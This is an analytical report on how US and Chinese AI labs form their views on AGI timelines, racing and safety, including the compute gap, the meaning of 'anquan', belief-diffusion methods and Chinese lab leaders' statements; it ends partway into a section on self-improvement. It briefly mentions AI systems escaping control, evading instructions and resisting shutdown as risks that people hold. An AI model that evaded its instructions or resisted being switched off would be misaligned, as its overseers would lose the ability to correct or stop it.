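# Where Chinese and Western AI Labs Get Their Views on AGI, Racing and Safety

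## The labs, the three beliefs and the question of origin

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most mental work. A few companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and people on both sides say that it will come soon, that it matters who gets it first, and that very capable AI could slip out of human control. It is much less clear whether they mean the same things and where each side got its ideas.

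There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions vary. *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses the term for systems that match or exceed human-level performance across most cognitive tasks. It doesn't specify skilled humans, and a system that matches the average person would presumably arrive before one that matches a good lawyer. An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Because definitions vary, two people who name the same year may be predicting different things. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. People who expect it soon after AGI often reason from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research.

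### The labs

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes Claude. Both rent almost all of their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, belongs to Google, the company with the most AI chips in the world. DeepMind can use only part of them because Google rents out much of the rest or puts it to other work, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

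China's field is more crowded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sets three American champions against a rotating cast of dozens. Some are start-ups:

- DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded, became famous in January 2025, when a model close to the best American ones took almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models, some of them jointly with Tsinghua University.
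- Moonshot makes Kimi, whose third version (K3) came out in July 2026.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, competes on price. A San Francisco start-up that switched to its M2.7 model cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

The others are technology giants with their own AI teams. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud group, has the Qwen team, whose models Airbnb uses for customer service. Tencent owns WeChat and rents top Nvidia chips from Oracle. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a chatbot called Doubao with about 380 million monthly users. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users every week, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast script from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

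Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and run the model on their own machines. The best American models are closed, and customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. Giving models away helps them spread quickly but earns little. China's six leading AI firms bring in about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

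### How far apart they stand

Analysts usually state the distance in months: how long ago did an American model first do as well as the best Chinese model does now? Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3, which came out that April, scored 146.8, so an American lab had passed V3.2's level seven and a half months before. (The error margins of the two scores overlap, so a month or two either way means little.)

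Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it sound like a tie. V3.2 scored about 6 percent below Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, then the highest scorer on the same index. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's annual AI Index and called it near parity. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported the 6 percent figure from Bloomberg's analysts, and *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state-run China Daily (2026), gave around 3 percent in October. These figures come from different scales, and none necessarily contradicts a lag of half a year.

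The size of the lag depends on the test. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on cyberattack skills alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by four months on average. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is some indirect evidence that the lag is narrowing.

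Kimi K3 does not seem to have closed the gap with the best American models, though the evidence comes from one domain and a small set of tests. K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later the two government institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 tasks that asked for working exploits of a browser component, the American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 tasks, while K3 never did.

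Six to seven months is a fair estimate of the lag for late 2026, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the same figure. Its author privately adds about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for a while and the usual estimates count from public release. The lag may grow. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

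The gap in computing power is far wider. According to ChinaTalk, the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even after counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. National totals give a lower ratio. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that customs records suggest about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch's earlier count of who owns the chips gave Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it left out large numbers of smuggled and rented chips. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, perhaps a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the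 capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese labs stay within seven months of Western labs with a sixteenth of the computing power. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the West's hardware advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. The evidence for distillation's effect is thin, as ChinaTalk concedes, and rests partly on DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

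### Three beliefs that people run together

A gap of half a year is short enough for each side to see the other as a rival, and one well-known American argument for speed starts from a similar estimate. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours quotes him. His conclusion also depends on when AGI arrives and how important it is. If AGI is forty years away, a month hardly matters, and if it is just another product, coming second means losing some market share.

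Two beliefs usually fill this gap. The first is that AGI is near, and the second is that a rival must not reach it first because the result would be catastrophic. The racing argument combines the second belief with the advice to get there first. Anthropic comes close to this argument in a paper on US–China competition, where it says it hopes democracies will "secure a commanding lead by 2028". A third belief, that humans could lose control of advanced AI and become unable to correct or stop it, often appears in the same conversations.

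None of these beliefs implies the others. Wen Gao, who directs a major Chinese AI lab and advises the government, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on recursively self-improving AGI, and warned that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Three years later, at a conference in Shanghai, he described AGI as a distant possibility. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports both statements. Gao could hold both views and have no opinion on which country should build AGI first. An engineer might expect AGI by 2030, think it will be as easy to switch off as any other software, and not care who builds it. A defence planner might think AGI is decades away and will be easy to control, and want their country to have it first because they could control it.

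Hard competition is therefore poor evidence that a lab believes the racing argument. A company with a fraction of its competitor's chips and revenue has commercial reasons to hurry, and a government that fears dependence on foreign technology has national reasons. This kind of catch-up competition doesn't require any view about AGI.

### The word anquan

Chinese statements about loss of control can be hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" often suggests extreme risks, such as a system that escapes its makers. *Anquan* can mean that, but it can also mean protecting a model against hackers or removing politically sensitive content from its answers. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not show which is meant. English has some of the same ambiguity. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and has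 since renamed it the AI Security Institute.

Two official texts show how much the meaning of *anquan* can vary. In July 2024 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. The call appears in a passage on public emergencies, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and the document covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan infers that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, though he says it is unclear exactly which ones. Eight months later China's internet regulator issued standards for AI *anquan* that list 31 risks. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. The standards require developers to test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions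 and to update the bank monthly.

The same ambiguity affects what companies sign. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, made a joint pledge on AI *anquan*, which some Western analysts saw as a surprising consensus on catastrophic risk. The China Media Project disagrees, noting that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the regulator's standards, and interprets the pledge as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first. The overlap is good evidence of what *anquan* covers in Chinese regulation but weaker evidence of what the firms' researchers worry about, because a company can help write rules on forbidden content while its researchers also fear a system they cannot stop. Finding out which fear a speaker has requires looking at the particular danger he describes and the remedy he proposes.

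### Why the origin of a belief matters

Suppose the head of a Chinese lab says that AI could escape human control. He may have taken the idea from Western researchers, in which case he may drop it if they change their minds or he loses confidence in them. If he believes it because his own engineers watched a model evade its instructions, a shift in Western opinion will have little effect on him, but several years of well-behaved models might change his mind. Or he may be responding to what the Western side does, in which case he will hold the belief, or at least keep stating it, only as long as he has that reason.

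China's signature on the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 29 parties recognised risks from frontier AI, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell these cases apart. Chinese officials had long worried that other countries would shut them out of international rule-making, and signing kept them included. They may also have shared the concern about frontier AI. Sheehan thought in 2024 that the signature alone could not settle whether they did. The motive matters because a government that signed to be included has little reason to act on the declaration once its place is secure.

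Origin also affects how much weight agreement deserves. Two groups that reached the same conclusion from separate evidence give an outsider two reasons to take it seriously. If one group was persuaded by the other's papers, the outsider has closer to one reason, plus the fact that a second set of competent people read the papers and did not object.

The origin of the labs' beliefs also affects what a government can expect from its own restraint. ChinaTalk used chips, distillation and release dates to estimate what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down, and concluded that the American lead could probably survive. That estimate covers only what Chinese labs would be able to do. Whether they would also choose to slow down depends on why they are hurrying. A lab that hurries because Washington has declared a race might slow down when Washington does, while one that hurries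 to win customers would see an opportunity to gain more of them.

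## Transmission, independent origin and reaction, and how to tell them apart

When the heads of an American lab and a Chinese lab say the same thing about AGI, there are at least five possible reasons:

- Transmission: one side took the belief from the other, through people, texts or institutions.
- Common source: both sides took it from the same third place, such as a research paper, a book or a university course.
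- Independent origin: each side reached it from its own evidence and would have done so without any contact.
- Reaction: one side holds it because of what the other says or does, though the other's reasons did not persuade it.
- Outward adoption: one side uses the words to satisfy regulators, investors or foreign partners, and doesn't believe them.

The reasons can mix, and they can change over time. A founder might put AGI in his pitch because investors like it, hire people who took the pitch seriously, and believe it himself three years later.

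### Where the explanations blur

Transmission is easy to confuse with a common source. Suppose two researchers studied under the same professor in Toronto, and one now works in San Francisco and the other in Beijing. The first publishes an argument about loss of control in 2022, and the second publishes much the same argument in 2024. Both may have learned it from the professor's lectures, even though the order of publication makes it look as if the idea went from San Francisco to Beijing. If the Beijing researcher would hold the view even if his old classmate had never published, the two labs had a common source. The idea still travelled from Canada to China, which is transmission of a kind, so anyone who claims transmission has to name the sender and the receiver.

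A common source can also look like independent origin. For example, two labs might each train a series of increasingly large models, find that performance rises predictably with size, and conclude that AGI is mostly a matter of scale. Their measurements are separate, but both labs may have learned which curve to plot from the same papers. If that curve is a poor guide to AGI, both will be wrong for the same reason.

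Two labs can, however, reach the same view independently by responding to the same facts. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) list six reasons why two friends might both jump off a bridge. In the last, the friends are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, and jumping is safer than staying, so neither needs the other's example. Similarly, two labs that each see their own models evade instructions could reach the same view without influencing each other.

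Whether a belief has an independent origin or is a reaction depends on what the evidence for it is about. The head of a Chinese lab may conclude from the export controls that his company can't rely on American chips. He worked this out himself, without anyone in Washington persuading him, but it is still a reaction because his evidence is the rival's behaviour. He would have much less reason to believe it if the controls were permanently lifted.

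Reaction and transmission can produce the same speech. A Chinese official might read an American essay arguing that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world, then cite it in a speech urging China to hurry. If the essay convinced him that AGI brings dominance, that is transmission. If it only convinced him that powerful Americans believe this and will act on it, that is reaction, and he might relax if they changed their minds.

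Outward adoption is often hard to identify because people in the same organisation can believe different things. A company might sign a safety pledge because the regulator expects it, then hire a team to carry it out, and that team may fully believe in the pledge even if the board doesn't. American companies also have audiences to please. In *Mandate of AI*, an essay about a nine-day tour of Chinese labs in spring 2026, Afra Wang writes that Silicon Valley learned long ago that convincing Washington of a race with China was a quick way to get what it wanted. If she is right, some American talk of a race is also outward adoption.

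### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced a version of this question in the nineteenth century. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, presented in 1888, Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of roughly 350 peoples and counted how often two customs occurred together. Naming a parent after the child coincided 22 times with the husband living among his wife's family, compared with 11 expected by chance. It coincided 14 times with a rule that the husband must avoid his wife's relatives, compared with four expected by chance. Tylor hoped to infer from such counts the causes at work across all of mankind.

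The statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience, objected that some of these peoples might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from common ancestors. *Parasites and politics*, a paper on cross-cultural research, quotes his phrase for such cases, "duplicate copies" of one original. The 22 coincidences might then count as only a handful of independent ones. Galton's problem is that cases that influence each other, or that share an ancestor, do not count as separate confirmations.

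Under a standard formula, *n* answers with a correlation of *r* between any two of them are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. For example, 17 Chinese firms signed the joint pledge on AI *anquan*. If the correlation between any two signatures were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 17 signatures would be worth 17/9, or about two, and adding more firms could never raise the total above two. At a correlation of 0.2, the 17 would be worth about four. The same arithmetic applies to American lab heads who all read the same few books and used to work for one another.

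Copying can also make unrelated beliefs look connected. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, a paper on spurious correlations between cultural traits, points out that two unrelated customs are more likely to correlate if both spread from neighbour to neighbour than if both change at random. Suppose Chinese researchers who expect AGI soon also tend to fear loss of control. The first belief may give them a reason for the second, or they may have picked up both from the same reading list.

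A statistician comparing several hundred societies can partly correct for borrowing and shared descent. Two countries are too few for this, so the evidence has to come from who said what, when, and in which words.

### How policies spread between states

Comparative political scientists long treated Galton's problem as an annoyance (Braun and Gilardi 2006), until some of them began to study the copying itself. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) ask why so many countries took up markets and democracy at about the same time. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 percent in 1980 to almost 60 percent in 2000. Simmons and her coauthors define diffusion as a pattern in which earlier choices in other countries systematically affect what a government decides. Their null hypothesis is that governments decide independently.

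An outside shock that affects everyone can produce similar changes in many places without diffusion. Cheaper transport and communication made it more expensive for any country to keep its economy closed, so governments could have opened up independently. They opened at very different speeds, which counts against a simple version of this explanation, although differences in domestic politics could also explain the speeds. A sudden jump in what AI models can do would be a similar shock, since every lab would see it at once.

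Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), distinguish four theories of how policies spread. In plain terms the mechanisms are learning, imitation, competition and coercion. Suppose one country makes AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and a second country follows:

- Learning: the second country's officials looked at the results abroad and judged that the tests worked.
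- Imitation: they copied the rule because respected experts and international bodies treat it as what a responsible state does.
- Competition: they feared that their own developers would lose foreign customers without a similar certificate.
- Coercion: the first country threatened to cut off their supply of chips.

Learning and imitation are forms of transmission, while competition is a form of reaction. Coercion can produce reaction or outward adoption, since a threat changes what officials do more easily than what they believe. Coercion is also hard to identify. Simmons and colleagues count softer methods as coercion, such as a monopoly on information or expertise, and they mention an argument that governments often accept International Monetary Fund loans because they want an outsider to impose the conditions. Even when there is an open threat, therefore, it may not have caused the policy.

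In the conclusion to a later book on the same subject, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and for imitation, which they call emulation. They think learning as economics textbooks describe it requires too much information to happen in practice. *Policy Diffusion*, a review of more recent work, similarly concludes that politicians filter other countries' experience through their own ideology.

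If AI follows the same pattern, much of the agreement between the two countries will be weak evidence that the shared beliefs are true. But these studies looked at how governments chose economic policies such as privatisation, whose effects can take years to appear and are hard to isolate. An engineer can sometimes repeat a rival's experiment in a week, so labs can probably learn from each other more easily than finance ministries can, at least about testable claims.

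### The tests

The simplest test is which came first, because nobody can take an idea from a text that doesn't exist yet. Wen Gao's 2021 paper on self-improving AGI came out the year before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not prompt the paper's warning. Western writing on the subject is much older, so the paper could still have drawn on it. Publication dates can also mislead, because people often hold a view for years before publishing it.

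A shared arbitrary detail is usually stronger evidence of transmission than a shared general idea. Mapmakers have sometimes drawn a street that does not exist so that they could tell if a rival copied their map. The real streets would prove nothing, because any surveyor would have drawn them. In AI policy, a comparable detail might be an odd phrase, or a rule that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, since there is no natural reason to choose that number over one half as large. By contrast, two people could easily arrive separately at the idea that a capable system might resist being switched off. Even a good arbitrary detail can't rule out a common source, because the detail in both documents may come from a third.

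Stronger belief among people with more contact also doesn't establish that contact persuaded them. Chinese researchers who attend Western safety conferences may worry more about loss of control than those who stay at home because people who already worry are more likely to attend. Shalizi and Thomas illustrate the problem with Ian and Joey, who became friends partly because both love thrills, though nobody has measured how much either of them does. If Joey jumps, that is evidence about his taste for thrills and, because Ian chose him as a friend, about Ian's taste too. Joey's jump therefore helps to predict whether Ian will jump later, even if Joey has no influence on him. Without strong assumptions or a way to measure the hidden trait, observation alone can't separate influence from like-minded people finding each other.

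Shalizi and Thomas describe one way round this, which is to find a second acquaintance who is just as similar but can't have had any influence, and see how much more closely the first one's behaviour matches. A rough equivalent for the conferences would be to compare researchers who attended with researchers who registered but could not get a visa. If those who attended were more worried afterwards than those who could not, the conference probably had some effect. Such data is rare, so contact mostly shows that transmission was possible.

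Another test is whether a belief varies with local conditions. A lab with a sixteenth of its rivals' computing power has reasons of its own to think that clever algorithms matter more than scale. If Chinese labs with few chips believe this and Chinese labs with many chips don't, the belief probably comes from their circumstances. If it is equally common in both groups, it is more likely to have come from outside. But people more readily import ideas that suit them, so a foreign idea can also fit local conditions. Rivals also create some of those conditions, including part of the chip shortage, so reaction remains a possible explanation even when a belief follows local conditions.

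Finally, the main test for outward adoption is whether conduct matches words. Wang asked one Chinese founder whether his company used Huawei's chips. He told her that it was required to buy them but didn't use them. The purchases were conduct, and they cost real money, but anyone who saw only the invoices would have thought he had embraced domestic chips. More telling evidence is what people do when nobody is checking, or what they do at some sacrifice when the authorities wouldn't have minded if they hadn't.

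A mismatch doesn't prove insincerity either. Someone can fear loss of control and still build the next model because he expects others to build it if he doesn't.

### A worked example

This example and all its numbers are invented. A Chinese lab publishes a safety policy containing a sentence identical to one in an American lab's earlier policy. An analyst wants to know whether the Chinese lab took the sentence from that policy.

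Before she looks at the clues, she gives transmission and independent origin odds of 1 to 1. She thinks identical wording has a probability of 0.8 under transmission and 0.1 under independent origin, so finding it multiplies the odds of transmission by 8. Later publication has a probability of 0.9 under transmission, rather than 1, because labs sometimes share drafts. Under independent origin its probability is 0.5, because either lab could have been first. Later publication therefore multiplies the odds by 1.8.

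1 × (0.8 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.5) = 14.4

The odds are now 14.4 to 1 in favour of transmission, a probability of 14.4/15.4, or about 94 percent. This result depends on the starting odds, so if she had first thought independent origin four times as likely as transmission, she would have ended at 3.6 to 1, or 78 percent.

Multiplying is valid only if, under either explanation, knowing one clue doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose she found the match by searching a database of older American documents. Any match would then have an earlier American date, whatever its origin, so the date adds no evidence and the odds fall to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. The search may also weaken the wording clue, because a chance match is more likely among thousands of documents. If that raises the probability of identical wording under independent origin from 0.1 to 0.4, the odds fall further to 2 to 1,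 or 67 percent.

The figure also falls if both labs might have copied the sentence from the same academic paper. Suppose she gives each of the three explanations a starting probability of one third, and thinks a common source would produce identical wording as often as transmission would (0.8), with either lab equally likely to publish first (0.5). She multiplies the two probabilities under each explanation and gets 0.72 for transmission, 0.40 for a common source and 0.05 for independent origin. She then divides each by their sum, 1.17, which gives transmission a probability of about 0.62.

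| Assumptions (illustrative) | Transmission | Common source | Independent origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two explanations, separate clues | 94% | not considered | 6% |
| Two explanations, date adds nothing | 89% | not considered | 11% |
| Three explanations, separate clues | 62% | 34% | 4% |
| Three explanations, date adds nothing | 47% | 47% | 6% |

In the third row, transmission is still 14.4 times as likely as independent origin. The matching sentence makes coincidence unlikely in every row, but it can't show whether the Chinese lab copied the American policy or the paper behind it. To find out, she would need a different clue, such as a mistake that appears in the American policy but not in the paper.

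### What public statements can show

Most of the evidence about what lab leaders believe comes from their public statements. A statement is evidence of a belief only to the extent that someone who holds the belief is more likely to make the statement than someone who doesn't.

Because of censorship, a lack of public warnings from Chinese lab heads is weak evidence that none of them are worried. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in ten of those who fear loss of control would warn about it publicly, and that one in fifty of those who don't fear it would do so anyway. If we start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a particular lab head fears it, a public warning raises that to 83 percent, while silence lowers it only to 48 percent.

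People can also keep quiet without being censored. When Wang and her companions asked researchers at Chinese labs about their goals, they repeatedly heard the same modest answer, "I want AI to replace myself." The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have publicly said that they are building AGI. Wang thinks the researchers were being careful in front of Westerners who might write down whatever they heard, and that an unspoken bargain leaves the large questions about AI's future to the state. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher on the same trip, thought that Chinese researchers have less ego, and that fewer of them hold or want sophisticated opinions about long-term risks. We can't tell from the researchers' answer which explanation is right, because either would account for it.

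Investors create the opposite problem by rewarding people for speaking. A founder who is raising money has a reason to say that AGI is close whether or not he believes it. If 90 percent of founders who believe it would say so to investors, and 80 percent of those who don't would too, then hearing a founder say it should raise an outsider's estimate that he believes it from 50 percent to only 53 percent. This applies at least as much in San Francisco as in Hangzhou. Warnings can also serve a commercial purpose, since calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power. A statement is better evidence of what the speaker believes when it goes against his interests, as when a founder tells his own investors that AGI is further off than they hoped.

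Translation can make views look more or less alike than they are. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean general-purpose AI, which may be just a model that does many jobs. A translator who always writes "AGI" will make some speakers sound more ambitious than they are. Using a stock English phrase such as "loss of control" can also make different originals read the same, so the test of shared detail has to use the original texts. Even a match in the originals may show only a shared vocabulary. Wang describes Chinese commentators who build their readership by translating Silicon Valley's debates, and their readers can pick up the American terms without accepting the American conclusions.

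A public statement shows fairly reliably what the speaker thought was safe or useful to say to a particular audience on a particular date. It is better evidence of belief when the speaker says the same thing to different audiences. Someone who gives the same account of AGI to officials, investors and their own engineers, and keeps giving it for years after it has gone out of fashion, probably believes it.

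## What Chinese lab leaders say about AGI and when it will arrive

The heads of several Chinese labs say openly that they are building AGI, but few give a date, and they don't all mean the same thing by the term. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek gave the fullest account while speaking privately to investors.

### Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting

In May 2026 Liang held a four-hour online meeting with investors. In July a purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated part of it. Liang has not confirmed that the text is genuine. Bloomberg had not verified it either when it reported on the leak in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. People familiar with the company told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had suspended its next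 funding round, partly because the online reports of his comments frustrated Liang. This suggests that he made similar comments, though not that every sentence in the transcript is accurate.

In the transcript, an investor asks whether AGI will arrive gradually, with no critical point. Liang agrees that there is no critical point but adds that the process is "non-linear", because AI can speed up research on AI. He says DeepSeek's first aim for each new model is for it to help build the next one faster, and he calls this the fastest route to AGI. For now, AI does this only together with people.

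He thinks the missing ability is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its makers have trained it. He expects general intelligence to follow easily once someone solves this, but says nobody in the world has found a method that works. When an investor asked for a timeline, he gave no date and replied that the problem might need many technologies.

Liang expects AI to go beyond what humans know. His example is AlphaGo, the Go program that in 2016 played a move so unusual that commentators first took it for a mistake. He also sees no limit yet to how much language models improve with scale. DeepSeek's endpoint may be robots, since ordinary people need help with food, clothing and travel more than they need a computer. But he doesn't think robots are the way to reach higher intelligence. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he called world models (systems that predict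 how their surroundings will respond to an action) irrelevant to that goal, and he expects self-improving AI to solve robotics afterwards.

Liang comes closest to defining AGI when he says he hopes it will build the next version of itself. This standard differs from matching skilled humans at most mental work, because an AI might design excellent AI models and still be a poor lawyer. Liang seems to assume that such an AI would soon gain the other skills.

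### What the other leaders mean by AGI

Zhipu's two leaders describe AGI differently. Tang Jie, the company's founder and chief scientist, gave a keynote on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu organised with Tsinghua University. In the keynote, which appears in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that the company began in 2019 with the question of whether machines could think even a little like humans. He called AGI very long-term work that brings no quick results. Today's chatbots might already meet the 2019 standard, depending on what counts as "a little".

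Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has a much more demanding definition of AGI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quotes an interview Zhang gave shortly before the company went public. Zhang would first build a brain that handles language and images and can judge the physical world. He would then give it hands and feet, let it act, and feed the results back so that it could modify its own model. A program that did all the work of a law firm would not be enough, because it could not act in the physical world.

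Yan Junjie of MiniMax told the main forum of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025 that AGI would surely arrive, according to GMT8 Press' *MiniMax founder Yan Junjie* (2025). Qian reports that Yan considers AGI inherently multimodal, meaning it must handle images, sound and video as well as text. In an interview with the state-run Global Times (2026), Yan said that AGI would have to be infrastructure for all of humanity, which describes who should benefit from AGI but not what it can do.

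Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reproduces the panel from the AGI-Next summit in English. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said on the panel that true AGI means solving rare problems that nobody else has worked out. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, spoke about self-learning rather than AGI. He thought it had already begun, since AI was helping to write the code it needs to run, and he expected gradual evolution rather than a sudden leap.

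Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says Yang Zhilin's Moonshot states its goal as "AGI and globalization". That goal is so general that it could cover almost any of the definitions above.

The term "AGI" also has commercial uses. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles". ByteDance and Zhipu sent flower baskets when it opened. A company that uses the term may mean little more than that it works in AI, so the surrounding detail matters more than the term itself.

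The leaders also disagree about how to reach AGI. In January Tang called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence, and predicted that a new approach would appear in 2026. A few months later, Liang said he saw no limit to scaling. Both want AI that keeps learning, but only Tang argued that the returns from making models larger no longer justify the cost.

### The 20 percent estimate at AGI-Next

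At AGI-Next, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin answered 20 percent, which became the most widely reported number from the event, and called that optimistic. Bloomberg instead reported that he put the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs at less than 20 percent. Lin's main reason was that American labs can devote large amounts of computing power to next-generation research, while Chinese labs use most of theirs to serve customers.

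The others agreed less than Bloomberg's report suggests. It grouped Yao with the cautious speakers, but in the Geopolitechs transcript he says China is highly likely to lead if it overcomes its shortage of advanced chips and finds more people willing to take big risks. Tang said the gap with the United States might be widening. When Global Times later asked Yan about the forecast, he said talent was the industry's biggest barrier.

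Lin's estimate has no bearing on when AGI will arrive, though some take it as doubt about AGI. He could have given 20 percent whether he expected AGI in 2028 or 2060. If anything, someone who expects AGI very soon has more reason to doubt that China will lead by then, because China has less time to catch up.

Lin came closer to a timeline when he discussed agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He said AI might solve tasks confined to a screen within the year, and that the exciting work of the next three to five years would be combining agents with robots. Most office work happens on a screen, so Lin was allowing for something close to AGI, by a common Western definition, by the end of 2026, although he didn't use the term.

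### Dates from both countries

American lab leaders give dates more readily than Chinese ones, mostly for the automation of software and AI research, which they treat as the step before AGI or the way to reach it. Qian reports forecasts by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Futu, a brokerage's news service, quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports a dated Chinese forecast from Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models. Another comes from the Fudan Development Institute's summary of a dialogue with Kai-Fu Lee, head of the start-up 01.AI.

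| Speaker | Forecast | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI can do most or all of what software engineers do | Within 6 to 12 months |
| Altman | Fully automated AI builds its own next generation | 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement occurs | 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 |
| Luo, March 2026 | "Self-evolution" is the biggest trend in AI | Over the next year |
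| Dialogue with Lee | AI can complete 90 percent of human tasks | Within two to three years |

Only the forecast from Lee's dialogue resembles a date for AGI in the ordinary sense, and it is about as early as any of the American forecasts. At least one entrepreneur in China therefore expects AGI soon, but that doesn't show that the view is common there. Luo predicted what people would work on, which is much easier to get right than what they would achieve.

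Chinese and Western companies both have financial reasons to sound confident about AGI. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, summarises as a warning that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. The centre also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Zhang described his robot brain just before his own company's share sale. The timing does not prove that either Anthropic or Zhang was insincere.

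Chinese leaders' reluctance to give dates is also hard to interpret. They may expect AGI later than the Americans do, or they may see no advantage in naming a year. ChinaTalk writes that, in the DeepSeek transcript, Liang doesn't sound like a man racing against time. It adds that a lab that is behind has a motive to hope the race is far from over.

### The turn to self-improvement in 2026

During 2026 several Chinese labs began to describe recursive self-improvement as a goal, though often under other names. For some years before that, Western observers could assume it was mainly an American interest.

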